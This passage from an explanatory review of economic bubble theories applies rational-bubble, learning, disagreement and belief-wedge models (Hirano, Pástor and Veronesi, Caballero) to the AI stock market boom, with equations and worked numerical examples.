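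$$(\xi_u-\lambda_u)(\rho-1) > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_u > \lambda_b = \xi_b$$

Here 1/*ρ* is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. If these conditions hold, if risk aversion is below one, and if the economy starts with enough knowledge, shares contain a bubble as long as growth is unbalanced, and the price-dividend ratio eventually grows exponentially. After the switch to balanced growth, the price equals fundamental value and the price-dividend ratio is constant.

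In the paper's numerical example, doubling knowledge raises the productivity of the knowledge-intensive good by 62% and that of unskilled labour by 15%. After the switch, it raises both by 7%. If the switch comes in period 40, the model's equations give the following results:

| | Start | Period 39 (boom) | Period 40 (after the switch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers in research | 31% | 72% | 31% |
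| Number of firms | 1 | 43 | 49 |
| Price-dividend ratio | 7.2 | 17.7 | 7.2 |
| Output (start = 100) | 100 | 231 | 148 |
| Value of all shares (start = 100) | 100 | 248 | 148 |
| Price of one share (start = 100) | 100 | 5.3 | 3.0 |

The stock market as a whole gains 148% during the boom, but a share in any one firm loses about 95% of its value because more and more firms divide the market.

The bubble in this example may also be very small. The paper doesn't specify a survival probability or a level of risk aversion for this example. With *γ* = 0.5 and a 99% chance of survival, the bubble makes up about 9% of the price in period 39. With a 90% chance, it makes up less than 0.001%, because the potential crash deepens slowly and continues to account for much of the asset's value. The price-dividend ratio more than doubles in both cases. A rising ratio can therefore come almost entirely from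 fundamental value, even in a model built to produce bubbles.

### Why knowledge outlasts the crash

The switch lowers output by 36% in the example, but the firms and their inventions remain, and output is still 48% higher than at the start. A longer boom leaves more knowledge behind. If the switch comes in period 50 instead of period 30, output is about 31% higher the same number of periods after the switch, and about 16% higher at the same date. Output also falls more after the longer boom, by 45% instead of 26%.

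These figures don't measure the bubble's own contribution, because a longer boom also means more periods of strong spillovers, which would add to knowledge even if shares sold at fundamental value. They also don't show that people are better off, because the generation that is old when the switch happens loses much of its savings, while later generations inherit the knowledge.

Hirano and colleagues isolate the bubble's contribution with a thought experiment about share issues. They split the share price into fundamental value *V* and bubble *B*, and let the founders of new firms receive only

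$$V_t + \chi B_t$$

for each share, where *χ* is between zero and one. Someone else, such as the financial sector, keeps the rest of the bubble. As founders get more of it, research pays better and more skilled workers choose it. Skilled wages rise and next period's knowledge increases, but current output and unskilled wages fall because fewer skilled workers are left in production.

Suppose 10% of the share price in period 39 of the example is a bubble. If founders receive all of that 10% rather than none of it, 71.8% of skilled workers do research instead of 70.2%, knowledge grows by 14.4% instead of 14.0%, and current output is 0.3% lower. The experiment covers a single period and holds share prices and existing knowledge fixed, so it can't establish the effect of an entire bubble.

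### Investors who live forever

With two-period lives, one period is about half an adult lifetime, which is a poor fit for a stock market boom. Hirano and colleagues therefore prove a similar theorem for people who live forever. New people keep arriving, each with a wage in their first period only. They save a fraction *β* of their wealth every period and spend the rest, so their share holdings change by the factor

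$$\frac{\theta_t}{\theta_{t-1}} = \beta\left(1+\frac{D_t}{Q_t}\right)$$

where *θ* is the number of shares a cohort owns. As the dividend yield approaches zero, this factor approaches *β*. If *β* is 0.95 and the yield is already negligible, a cohort has sold about 64% of its shares after 20 periods. Nobody has to accumulate shares forever without spending the proceeds, so this economy has no "ultimate fool".

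The new arrivals are essential because they buy what everyone else sells. Real stock markets do receive new savings from young workers, though older workers also save from their wages.

### Demanding assumptions

Risk aversion below one is low for this literature. In the models discussed earlier, Wachter and Wachter use 3 and Chen uses 4. With either value, the crash condition fails in an economy where the potential loss keeps growing. Hirano and colleagues show that complete collapse still requires *γ* below one when people can save more or less as returns change, so the requirement doesn't come from assuming a fixed savings rate.

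The assumption about the crash is at least as restrictive. When the switch comes, the lower exponents apply to all existing knowledge, not only to new discoveries. In period 40 of the example, the productivity of the knowledge-intensive good is about 90% lower than it would have been without the switch, and that of unskilled labour is 32% lower. It is hard to see why existing knowledge would become less productive as a technology matures, since slower progress would normally leave people as productive as they already were.

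The bubble depends on this loss of productivity. If the switch ended the uneven gains but left productivity at the level it had reached, wages and share prices would barely fall, and the payoff ratio would stay close to one. The sum of infinitely many terms close to one is infinite, so Theorem 1 would rule out the bubble. Under the theorem, an AI bubble would therefore require an event that makes workers and firms lose most of what they had gained from AI, which is much worse than models no longer improving.

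The model also requires investors to accept very poor returns. In the earlier example with a 90% chance of survival, the average return, including the chance of a crash, is 3.7% in the first period. It falls to −2.6% by the tenth and eventually approaches −5.5%, the limit from Blanchard's reasoning for an economy growing at 5%. The young still buy because they have no better way to save. According to Hirano and colleagues, adding other assets would not help them, since identical savers would all hold the same mix and the theorem would apply to that mix. Actual investors could buy inflation-protected government bonds, which have a positive yield.

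If knowledge initially favours the knowledge-intensive good, the theorem also requires the inputs to be hard to substitute for each other, meaning an elasticity of substitution below one. The paper cites studies that estimate an elasticity below one, but one of them, by Gechert and colleagues (2022), is about capital and labour in general. If AI raised the elasticity above one, the theorem would instead require new knowledge to help unskilled labour more than the knowledge-intensive good.

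Hirano and colleagues reply to one version of this objection by examining the usual alternative, balanced growth. In their model, the price-dividend ratio stays constant only if knowledge benefits both inputs equally or the elasticity of substitution between them is exactly one, as in a Cobb-Douglas production function. Economists often make such assumptions because balanced growth is convenient, but the assumptions rule out rational bubbles on shares from the start. This is a good reason to be wary of models with balanced growth, though the paper acknowledges that unbalanced growth isn't sufficient for a bubble.

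The boom in the technology model ends by chance. The model doesn't include firms' decisions to adopt the technology or explain why the spillovers weaken, so it can't be used to predict when an AI boom would end. Other theories do explain the timing. *Endogenous collapse of resource-rational bubbles* (Kobayashi, 2026) models investors who don't know exactly when trades will happen but could pay to find out. As the price rises, a crash becomes more likely, and the bubble collapses when finding out becomes worthwhile. That bubble depends on incomplete information, whereas investors in the technology model all share the same beliefs.

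### AI services and land

Hirano's *On the AI Bubble* adapts the theory to firms that sell AI services. Entrepreneurs choose between founding such a firm and working for a wage, and the firms' dividends come from subscriptions and usage fees. The spillover is a data network effect. More users generate more data, which improves the models and attracts more users. The effect weakens at an unknown date, perhaps because computing gets too expensive or useful data runs out.

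In this version, people consume only when old and care only about their average payoff, so risk aversion is zero. Wages pay for all the AI services that survive from the previous period:

$$P_t(1-\delta)K_t = w_t M_t$$

*P* is the share price per unit of AI services, *K* the stock of AI services, *δ* its depreciation rate, *w* the wage and *M* the number of workers. The price-dividend ratio is therefore proportional to total wages divided by total dividends. Suppose AI services double relative to labour, after adjusting both for productivity. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, total wages double relative to total dividends, and so does the price-dividend ratio. If the elasticity is 2, the ratio falls by 29%, so mass automation would work against this bubble too.

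Hirano finds that a bubble must appear if the stock of AI services keeps growing and

$$(1+\epsilon-\mu)(1-\sigma) > 0$$

where *σ* is the elasticity, and *ε* and *μ* are the strengths of the spillovers to AI services and labour. The 1 represents growth in AI services themselves. A bubble can therefore arise here even when both spillovers are equally strong, which rules it out in the model with research.

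The bubble can also spread to land. Hirano adds land to the model and assumes that AI raises its productivity less than labour's, so land rents grow more slowly than wages. Savers put part of their growing wages into land, so land prices grow faster than rents, just as share prices grow faster than dividends. Both bubbles last as long as the strong spillovers do and collapse together, so moving savings from AI shares into land would not protect savers from this crash.

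Hirano lists *Overvalued Stock Prices and the AI Bubble*, a 2026 paper with Shunsuke Hori, among the work behind this version. The two had already studied land on its own in *Temporarily Explosive Land Price Dynamics* (Hirano and Hori, 2025). In that model, a strong spillover makes output proportional to capital until a random event weakens the spillover. Land prices grow explosively only if the economy also has high leverage, meaning that people borrow a lot relative to their own wealth. A revised version, *A Macroeconomic Model with Rational Exuberance* (Hirano and Hori, 2025), attributes the land boom to growth and high leverage, and the price-dividend ratio of land falls sharply afterward. Borrowing plays no such role in the stock market models, where the young buy shares entirely out of their own income.

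## High prices from learning and disagreement

In the rational-bubble models, all investors share the same beliefs. But buyers of AI shares have to guess how fast profits will grow, and their guesses differ. Uncertainty about growth can raise a share's fundamental value, and disagreement can push the price above what any buyer thinks the dividends are worth.

### Why uncertain growth raises value

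Suppose the discount rate is 8% and a share's dividends will grow forever at either 3% or 7%, with equal odds. By the constant-growth formula, the share is worth 20 times next year's dividend if growth is 3% and 100 times if it is 7%. An investor who can't tell which it will be should pay the average, 60. If growth were certain to be 5%, the share would be worth only 33 times the dividend, although average growth is the same. Two extra points of growth add 67 to the multiple, while two fewer points take away only 13. In general,

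$$E\left[\frac{1}{r-g}\right] > \frac{1}{r-E[g]}$$

A share's value rises quickly as its growth becomes less certain, even if expected growth stays the same. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives the example of a share with a $1 dividend and a 10% discount rate. The share is worth $20 if growth is certain to be 5%, $20.83 if growth is equally likely to be 4% or 6%, and $55.56 if it is equally likely to be 1% or 9%.

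Pástor and Veronesi (2009) note in *Learning in Financial Markets* that every possible growth rate has to be below the discount rate. Uncertainty about growth also adds value when the growth is temporary, as fast growth must be. In *Stock Valuation and Learning about Profitability* (2002), Pástor and Veronesi compare a firm that is certain to grow by 10% a year with one that is equally likely to grow by 5% or 15% a year. After ten years, $1 million grows to $2.59 million in the first firm and to an average of $2.84 million in the second.

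If the growth rate is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ* and lasts *T* years, uncertainty multiplies the firm's expected size by

$$e^{\sigma^2T^2/2}$$

With a standard deviation of five percentage points, that adds 13% over ten years and 65% over twenty. (The 2002 working paper prints *T* where this formula has *T*², which makes the effect look much smaller.)

### How bad news can cause a crash

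The investor who paid 60 times the dividend may later learn that growth will be 3%. The multiple then drops to 20, a loss of two thirds. But 60 was the right price given what she knew then, because the multiple was equally likely to rise to 100.

Less decisive news, such as one mediocre year, also has a large effect. Suppose growth in a single year typically differs from its long-run rate by five points. Dividend growth of only 2% this year is then about 1.6 times as likely if the long-run rate is 3% as if it is 7%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the long-run rate is 7% falls from 50% to 38%, and the multiple falls 16%, from 60 to 51.

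When beliefs are normally distributed, the revision to expected long-run growth is the year's surprise multiplied by

$$m = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2/\hat\sigma^2}$$

where *σ* is now the noise in a single year's growth and *σ̂* is the investor's uncertainty about the long-run rate. If the noise is five points and the uncertainty two, a ten-point disappointment lowers expected growth by 1.4 points. If the uncertainty is four points, it lowers expected growth by 3.9. The uncertainty that raises the price therefore also makes it fragile.

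Uncertainty about dividend growth helps explain why share prices move so much more than dividends. Pástor and Veronesi report that American share returns since the war have had a volatility of about 17% a year, against 5% for dividend growth. In their example, the discount rate is 10%, and investors expect dividends to grow by 3% a year but are uncertain about that rate by two percentage points. Dividend volatility of 5% then produces return volatility of about 20%.

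### Young firms and the Nasdaq boom

A firm with a short record should be more expensive than an otherwise identical older one, because investors know less about it. Pástor and Veronesi (2003) tested this using the market-to-book ratio, which is the market value of a firm's shares divided by its net worth in the accounts. In American data, the median ratio falls from 2.25 one year after listing to 1.25 after ten years.

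Young firms might have better prospects, so Pástor and Veronesi also controlled for current and future profitability. A typical one-year-old firm was still valued over 5% higher than an otherwise identical two-year-old, and over 12% higher if neither paid dividends. The effect of age also remained when they controlled for later share returns, which should have been poor if investors had been too optimistic about young firms.

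In their next paper, *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, published in 2006, they examined whether the same idea could explain the internet boom. The Nasdaq index peaked at 5,049 on 10 March 2000 and stood at 1,114 in October 2002. In a draft of the paper, Pástor and Veronesi (2004) calculated how much uncertainty about future profitability would justify the peak.

At the peak, Nasdaq firms had a market-to-book ratio of 8.55. Suppose investors expected these firms' return on book equity to exceed that of older companies by three points a year, for 20 years on average, and required an extra return of 3% a year for holding shares in general. If they were certain of the three-point advantage, the ratio should have been 4.87, but uncertainty of 3.38 points about it would raise the ratio to 8.55. That much uncertainty also implies share-price volatility of about 47% a year, close to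 the 41–47% observed in 2000. Without uncertainty, the implied volatility was about 25%.

The same explanation also fits the crash. Nasdaq firms' return on equity fell from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000. An investor with the beliefs above would have cut the expected advantage from 3 points to 0.9, which would have lowered the market-to-book ratio from 6.9 at the end of 1999 to 3.4 a year later. The actual ratio fell to 3.5.

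The calculation shows that rational investors could have paid these prices, but it is weaker evidence that they did. At the end of 1999 Nasdaq firms were earning about 10% on their book equity and older companies nearly 19%, so a lasting three-point advantage required a large turnaround. Pástor and Veronesi partly defend this assumption with analysts' growth forecasts, but the analysts may have shared the market's optimism. If investors expected competition to arrive after 15 years instead of 20, the necessary advantage rises to five points. For Amazon and the travel site Priceline, the necessary advantage was about ten points. High volatility is not conclusive evidence of rational pricing either, because prices also swing when excitable traders set them. Pástor and Veronesi do not claim that investors were fully rational.

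### When a company's risk becomes everyone's risk

Even good news about a technology can eventually lower share prices. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi model an old economy that produces almost everything and a few small firms that try out a new technology. Nobody knows how much the technology would add to the yearly return on capital, but the best initial guess is zero, with a standard deviation of four percentage points. After eight years of watching the small firms, a single investor who represents the whole population decides whether to convert the old economy to the new technology. The conversion can't be undone.

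She converts it if the gain she expects, $\hat\psi$, is large enough:

$$\hat\psi \ge \frac{-\ln(1-\kappa)}{A} + \frac{(\gamma-1)A\hat\sigma^2}{2}$$

*κ* is the fraction of capital that conversion uses up, *γ* is risk aversion, *σ̂* is the remaining uncertainty, and *A* is a measure of the time left to enjoy the gain. In their main example, *κ* is 10%, *γ* is 4, *A* is about 18 and *σ̂* is about 3.5 points. The required gain is about 3.9 points a year, of which only 0.6 covers the cost of conversion. The rest compensates for the risk that the technology disappoints after everyone has adopted it. At the start, the chance of adoption is about 2%.

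As long as adoption is unlikely, a failure would hurt the small firms but hardly affect anyone's total wealth. Investors therefore ask for little extra return, and good news raises share prices because it raises expected profits. As adoption becomes likely, the same uncertainty starts to affect the whole economy. The shares would now lose value when everybody is poorer, so investors require a higher return and pay less for the same expected profits. Wachter and Wachter's equity premium rises with the size of the AI sector for the same reason.

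The formulas give a sense of how strong this is. Compare an expected gain just below the threshold with one just above it. The small firms' expected payments are practically the same, but adoption multiplies their share price by

$$e^{-\gamma A^2\hat\sigma^2}$$

which is about 0.2 in the main example. Adoption makes the shares worth 80% less, yet the investor chooses it because she expects to be richer. Actual prices would fall more gradually, as the odds of adoption rise.

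Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories. In those that ended in adoption, the small firms' market-to-book ratio rose and then fell by an average of 2.9 over five years. Nobody in the model could have profited by predicting this. Across all 50,000 histories, average returns matched what investors had expected. The pattern appears only when a historian picks out the technologies that succeeded, because their chance of adoption went from 2% to 100%.

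### Evidence from railways and the internet

If a technology's risk spreads to the whole economy, its shares should move more closely with the rest of the market. Economists measure this with beta, the average percentage change in a share's price when the market changes by 1%. Pástor and Veronesi estimated beta for Nasdaq shares against the older New York exchanges, and for American railway shares against other shares.

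| | Internet | Railways |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in beta | 1.0 to 2.0 (1997 to mid-2002) | about 0.2 to 1.8 (1850 to 1856) |
| Fall in the technology's shares | 78% (March 2000 to October 2002) | 58% (June 1853 to October 1857) |
| Fall in other shares | much smaller | 34% |
| Price-dividend ratio of the technology's shares | – | 24.9 to 6.5 (1846 to 1857) |
| Price-dividend ratio of other shares | – | 14.0 to 9.1 (1846 to 1857) |

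They conclude that railways were adopted on a large scale around 1857 and the internet by 2002. Some of their evidence comes from outside the stock market. American railway mileage more than tripled in the 1850s, and the first railway bridge over the Mississippi opened in 1856. Productivity growth rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 and 2005.

The railway figures are rough. Each beta comes from 36 monthly returns, and before 1848 no month has usable returns for more than five railway shares. A banking panic hit the market in 1857. The dates of adoption come largely from the peaks in beta and the troughs in prices, so the same data aren't independent evidence that adoption caused prices to fall.

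The two accounts of the Nasdaq crash are also in some tension. In the 2006 paper, prices fell because investors got bad news about technology firms' profits. In the 2009 paper, they fell because the internet was succeeding and its risk had spread through the economy. Both can be true if the gains went to the firms and people who used the internet. But a theory is hard to refute if it can explain a crash by either the failure or the success of the technology.

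The bigger difficulty in applying the 2009 model to AI is investment. The model assumes that a new technology uses a negligible amount of capital until it is adopted, and Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge that it therefore can't explain the unused optical fibre of the 1990s. Investment in AI is already large, with five companies spending about 2.5% of American GDP.

### Paying for someone else's optimism

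So far every investor has read the evidence in the same way. Now suppose there are two large groups of investors with plenty of money, represented by Ann and Ben. A share will make one payment in two years, and news about the company will arrive in one year. Ann and Ben both think good and bad news are equally likely, but Ann reacts more strongly to either. Nobody can sell the share short, and the example omits discounting to keep the numbers simple.

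| | Ann's estimate of the payment | Ben's estimate of the payment | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| After good news | $100 | $80 | $100 |
| After bad news | $40 | $60 | $60 |
| Today | $70 | $70 | $80 |

Today they agree that the payment is worth $70 on average. But if the news is bad, Ann can sell to Ben for $60 instead of holding something she values at $40. If the news is good, Ben can sell to Ann for $100. For either of them, the asset will therefore be worth $100 after good news and $60 after bad news, so each will pay $80 today. The extra $10 is the value of being able to sell to whoever turns out to be more optimistic.

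Michael Harrison and David Kreps proved in 1978 that such a price can exceed every investor's valuation of the dividends. This overvaluation is driven by beliefs and is not a rational bubble, because Ann and Ben can't both be right about what the news means.

The high price depends on the limit on short selling. If Ben could freely bet against the share at $100, and Ann could do so at $60, prices might settle halfway between their estimates, at $90 and $50. Today's price would then be $70.

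One objection to Harrison and Kreps's model is that its investors never learn. *Why Bubbles Occur* describes a 1996 model by Stephen Morris in which investors learn and their beliefs eventually converge on the truth, but under some conditions the price early on still exceeds every investor's valuation. This would make overvaluation most likely when a technology is new and investors have little record to learn from.

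José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong (2003) attributed the disagreement to overconfidence. In their model, investors receive equally informative signals, but each thinks her own is more accurate. The most optimistic investors again set the price and pay extra for the chance to resell.

Disagreement doesn't by itself explain a crash, because a new optimist can always replace the last one. Debt is one explanation, since optimists who bought with borrowed money may have to sell to pessimists after a loss. But investors in the dot-com boom borrowed little against technology shares. Hong and colleagues (2006) pointed instead to company insiders, who became free to sell their shares around the time prices fell. Optimists who dislike risk limit how much of one company they hold, so less optimistic buyers had to take the rest, at a lower price.

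Ofek and Richardson (2003) thought limits on short selling partly explained the high prices of internet shares in that boom, but Pástor and Veronesi cite a 2006 study by Battalio and Schultz that argued the limits were not responsible.

### Why informed investors may ride a bubble

In 2003, Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier showed why professional investors who recognise an overvaluation may prefer to wait rather than end it by selling. *Why Bubbles Occur* explains the idea through a later version by Antonio Doblas-Madrid (2012), in which technology shares rise at first because the technology is improving. When the improvement stops, investors find out one after another, and none knows how many others already know.

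A fund that learns the price is too high has to weigh the next gain against the risk of a crash. Suppose the price will rise by 2% this month if the boom continues and fall by 30% if it ends. Staying invested is profitable on average if the chance of a crash this month is below 6.25%. A fund that may be among the first to know could reasonably think the chance is lower, and every fund may think so, including the last to find out. The price can therefore keep rising after everybody knows it is too high.

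In Doblas-Madrid's model, investors buy overpriced shares because they can't tell why the owner is selling. Some owners need cash urgently and will sell at any price, so a buyer could be getting a bargain from one of them or an overpriced share from a fund that knows it is overpriced.

Backward induction doesn't rule out this kind of bubble, even with a known last day of trading, because the argument works only if everyone knows that everyone else knows the share is overpriced. Unlike a rational bubble among people with the same information, this kind must eventually burst.

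### Rational disagreement and irrational beliefs

Barlevy thinks rational disagreement is enough to produce realistic bubbles, though many economists have concluded that they require irrational investors. Rational people must revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but they can start from different beliefs about something nobody has seen before. In the example above, Ann may be overconfident, or she may have had a different but reasonable view of AI from the beginning. Her trades and the price of $80 are the same either way.

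The distinction matters more for policy. A regulator who stops overconfident people from buying is overruling their judgement for their own good. If investors are rational, she would need to justify stepping in by pointing to a harm they would recognise themselves, such as the resources wasted when high prices lead people to create too many overpriced assets.

In the model of Barberis and colleagues (2018), some investors make the mistake of extrapolating, meaning that they expect recent high returns to continue. Good dividends lead them to buy, which raises the price and seems to confirm their expectations. When they run out of money to invest, the price stops rising, their expectations fall, and they sell.

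Rational investors could in principle profit by betting against the extrapolators. But in this model they buy early in the boom, because they foresee the extrapolators' purchases, and only later want to sell short. By then, short selling may be too costly or risky. A person who has invested sensibly for years may also become less sensible when faced with something entirely new, which weakens the older objection that foolish investors lose their money and stop mattering.

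### Telling the explanations apart

A chart of a boom and a crash fits all these theories, so a test needs other data.

| | Learning | Disagreement | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes expectations | news about profits and adoption | news that investors interpret differently | past returns |
| Average returns after a boom | fair for the risk | low | low |
| Effect of easier short selling | little | lower prices | lower prices, if rational investors have enough money |
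| Beta of the new technology's shares | rises as adoption nears | no clear prediction | no clear prediction |

The rise in beta is Pástor and Veronesi's best evidence against a purely psychological explanation, though they accept that psychology could also have contributed. Returns after booms also give the learning explanation some support. Greenwood and colleagues' study of industry booms, as Wang and Chen summarise it, found that steep price rises make a crash more likely but do not necessarily lead to lower average returns.

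Data on disagreement are harder to interpret. Diether, Malloy and Scherbina found in 2002 that shares earn lower returns when analysts' profit forecasts differ more, as one would expect if pessimists couldn't sell short. But Pástor and Veronesi describe a 2004 model by Timothy Johnson in which investors are rational, and it produces the same pattern for companies with debt. Heavy trading is ambiguous too. Internet shares changed hands three times as often as others in the late 1990s, but Pástor and Veronesi think rational investors with different information could have traded that much.

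Applications to AI are still mostly by analogy. Advisor Perspectives uses Pástor and Veronesi's work to forecast that the valuation ratios of AI shares will fall as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer, but not to forecast when the boom will end or whether it will end badly. Share prices can rise even as these ratios fall. If a company's profits triple while its price-earnings ratio halves, its share price rises 50%. Wang and Chen suggest that sentiment and disagreement could enter through small investors' attention, AI-themed funds and competition for stakes in private companies.

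The theory of disagreement should apply best to private companies, because pessimists can hardly bet against them. If optimists had been setting the price of a developer such as Anthropic, its shares should tend to fall after a stock market listing, as short selling becomes easier and insiders become free to sell, even without bad news about its profits. If learning alone explained the high price, these changes should have little effect. Researchers could also repeat the beta test on AI shares, but they would need an index that excludes the largest AI companies, because those companies already make up so much of the market.

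## How temporary overvaluation can leave lasting capital

A company with expensive shares can raise money cheaply and build more data centres, which remain after the share price falls. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero (2026) works out when this makes the economy permanently larger. In the July 2026 version of his model, the overvaluation has to last until firms have installed so much capital that its owners want to keep replacing it even after they stop overvaluing it.

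Caballero opens with a looser historical version of this argument. John Maynard Keynes thought in 1931 that the investment of the late 1920s had enormously enriched the world, even though some of it had been ill-judged. But capital wears out, so a theory of a permanent legacy has to explain why anyone would keep paying to maintain or replace the capital after the boom.

The overvaluation in Caballero's model comes from a mistaken belief about the return on capital, not from a rational bubble. All investors share this belief, so nobody is counting on a resale to someone more optimistic.

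### Capital that does the work of labour

Firms in the model own two kinds of capital. Conventional capital, *K<sub>c</sub>*, includes buildings and machines. AI capital, *K<sub>ℓ</sub>*, includes data centres that run trained models. Output is

$$Y = A K_c^{\alpha} N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad N = 1 + \gamma K_\ell$$

where *N* is effective labour. The 1 stands for all human workers together, and each unit of AI capital adds *γ* to their work. *A* is overall productivity, and *α* determines how much conventional capital matters. Firms can use only a limited amount of AI capital, because data, power or their own ability to reorganise eventually runs short.

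The dividend schedule, *d*(*K*), gives the yearly payment to owners per unit of total capital *K*. It has three parts. When capital is scarce, wages are low, and firms gain more from another machine than from replacing cheap labour. They use no AI, and each extra machine earns less than the one before. Once capital reaches a level *K*<sub>AI</sub>, AI becomes worth installing. Firms then add AI capital and conventional capital together, so an extra unit of capital keeps earning the same amount:

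$$d_{\text{flat}} = \gamma w$$

Here *w* is the wage. A unit of AI capital that does 0.42 of a worker's job earns 0.42 of a wage. When firms reach the limit on AI capital, the payment per unit starts to fall again.

### Owners who save more as they grow richer

Workers in the model spend all their wages, and a separate group of people owns all the capital. These owners value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy. If their wealth *W* and consumption *c* are constant, they must be spending exactly what they earn, so *c* = *RW*, where *R* is the return on their wealth. Caballero's assumptions about their preferences also imply

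$$R = \rho - \theta c$$

where *ρ* is their impatience and *θ* is the strength of their desire for wealth. Putting the two conditions together gives

$$R = \frac{\rho}{1+\theta W}$$

With *ρ* at 7% and *θ* at 1, owners require a return of 3.5% if their wealth is 1 and only 2.3% if it is 2. AI shifts income from workers, who save nothing, to owners, who save more as they get richer. The economy can therefore hold more capital at a lower interest rate.

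### The low, threshold and high states

Investment depends on Tobin's *q*, the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it. Capital grows at the rate

$$\psi \ln q - \delta$$

where *δ* is depreciation and *ψ* measures how strongly firms respond to share prices. Capital stays constant when *q* equals $\bar q = e^{\delta/\psi}$, which is about 1.13 in Caballero's numerical example. All the model's steady states have this same *q*. An economy can therefore keep a large amount of capital for ever, but it can't keep unusually high prices for that capital.

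Owners will hold a unit of capital at the price $\bar q$ only if it pays enough each year to cover depreciation and their required return. Caballero calls this the carrying cost:

$$\Phi(K) = \bar q\left[\delta + \frac{\rho}{1+\theta \bar q K}\right]$$

It is the user cost of capital times the price of capital, where the required return falls as owners get richer. The economy is in a steady state when *d*(*K*) = Φ(*K*).

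In the example, the dividend is above the carrying cost when capital is very scarce. As capital grows, the dividend falls faster than the carrying cost, and the two become equal at the low state. When AI deployment begins, 100 units of capital pay a dividend of 8.90 a year, less than the carrying cost of 9.04. The dividend then stays at 8.90 while the carrying cost falls to 8.68 by the time firms reach the limit on AI, so the two are equal again along the way, at the threshold. Beyond the limit, the dividend starts falling again and meets the carrying cost for the last time at the high state.

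Caballero gives the inputs and the three levels of capital, and the model's equations give the rest:

| | Low state | Threshold | High state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (low state = 100) | 100 | 111 | 133 |
| Yearly payment on 100 units of capital | 9.11 | 8.90 | 8.56 |
| Interest rate | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Output (low state = 100) | 100 | 104 | 111 |
| Wage (low state = 100) | 100 | 101 | 104 |
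| Workers' share of output | 67% | 65% | 62% |

An economy can settle in either the low state or the high state. At the threshold, slightly more capital would move it towards the high state, and slightly less would return it to the low state.

If owners did not value wealth for its own sake, *θ* would be zero and the carrying cost would be the same at every level of capital. The schedules would then normally cross only once, and no boom could have a permanent effect. Any permanent effect in this model therefore depends on the saving habits of the rich as much as on AI.

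### Why rational investors stay in the low state

Investors in the low state won't bid up the price of capital, even if they foresee the high state. Between the low state and the threshold, capital earns less than its carrying cost, so investors will hold it only if its price keeps rising to make up the difference. But a higher price leads to more investment, which owners have to fund by consuming less. Caballero concludes that every such price path eventually leaves owners with nothing to consume or breaks another condition of rational pricing. Investors foresee this, so the price never starts to rise.

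Above the threshold, capital earns more than its carrying cost, so investors can rationally pay a high price that gradually falls. The high state therefore sustains itself once the economy is close enough to it, but rational investors never move the economy there from the low state. Part of this argument relies on assumptions about the model's overall behaviour that Caballero checks in the numerical example but does not prove in general.

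### How a belief wedge raises investment

Now suppose investors expect capital to earn more than it does. The belief wedge, *x*, is the extra return that they expect but do not receive. It adds nothing to output, but it changes what they will pay. If the wedge were permanent, owners would settle for a true return of

$$R = \frac{\rho - x}{1+\theta W}$$

The carrying cost would fall, *q* would rise above $\bar q$, and firms would install capital faster than it wore out.

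The required wedge is the smallest mistake that makes the path to the high state look worthwhile from a given amount of capital. Caballero finds that, for any *K* up to the threshold *K<sub>M</sub>*,

$$x^*(K) = \theta\,(d_{\text{flat}} - \bar q\delta)\,\bigl(K_M - \max\{K, K_{\text{AI}}\}\bigr)$$

In the example, the required wedge is 0.29 percentage points a year in the low state.

Before AI deployment begins, the required wedge does not change as capital grows. The belief has to be strong enough to get the economy past *K*<sub>AI</sub>, where the dividend falls furthest below the carrying cost (by 0.14 per 100 units of capital), and starting closer to that point does not reduce the shortfall there.

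Once deployment has begun, each extra unit of capital reduces the required wedge by the same amount, because the dividend stays flat while owners' growing wealth lowers the return they require. In the example, capital has to grow by 3.5% before the required wedge starts to fall and by about 11% before it reaches zero. From then on, the economy can continue to the high state without any mistaken belief.

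### How long the belief has to last

Investors keep receiving noisy evidence about the extra return. In the case Caballero studies, the true extra return is zero, and the belief fades according to

$$x(t) = \frac{x_0}{1+h_0 t}$$

where *x*<sub>0</sub> is the initial belief and *h*<sub>0</sub> is the initial speed of learning. If *h*<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, investors treat their first estimate as if it summarised ten years of evidence. Ten more years without an extra return then cut the estimate in half. If *h*<sub>0</sub> is 0.5, they treat it as only two years' worth.

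Suppose the required wedge is 2% and investors start with a belief of 4%:

| Years since the start | Belief if *h*<sub>0</sub> = 0.1 | Belief if *h*<sub>0</sub> = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The slow learners can support the boom for ten years and the fast learners for two, unless the requirement has started to fall by then. If new AI capital has lowered the requirement to 1% by that point, the slow learners can support the boom until year 30 and the fast learners until year 6.

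Even when the belief exceeds the required wedge, capital has to grow quickly enough to reach the threshold. In Caballero's example, if *q* stays 1% above $\bar q$, capital grows by about 0.4% a year and takes 27 years to cross the threshold. At 3% above, it takes nine years. Prices can't go much higher, because a 3% premium already raises investment spending by 27% at the start and cuts owners' consumption by about 45%. A premium of 6.6% would leave them nothing to consume, and even then the crossing would take more than four years. Caballero proves that if investors learn fast enough, no amount of initial optimism will get the economy across the threshold.

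He illustrates this with two booms that both start with a belief of 5%. In one, *h*<sub>0</sub> is 0.05, the belief takes 20 years to halve, and the economy reaches the threshold. In the other, *h*<sub>0</sub> is 1, the belief halves in a year, and the boom fails. The belief stays above the initial requirement of 0.29% for about 16 years, but for most of that time it is too weak to produce much investment.

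Uncertainty therefore shortens the boom. Investors in this model price capital on their average estimate alone, and they abandon that estimate sooner when they are less sure of it. In Pástor and Veronesi's models, by contrast, uncertainty raises prices directly.

### What success and failure look like

| | During the boom | If capital crosses the threshold in time | If the belief fades first |
|---|---|---|---|
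| Price of capital (*q*) | above normal | returns to normal along the path to the high state | jumps below normal, then recovers |
| Capital | grows | settles at the high state | shrinks back to the low state |
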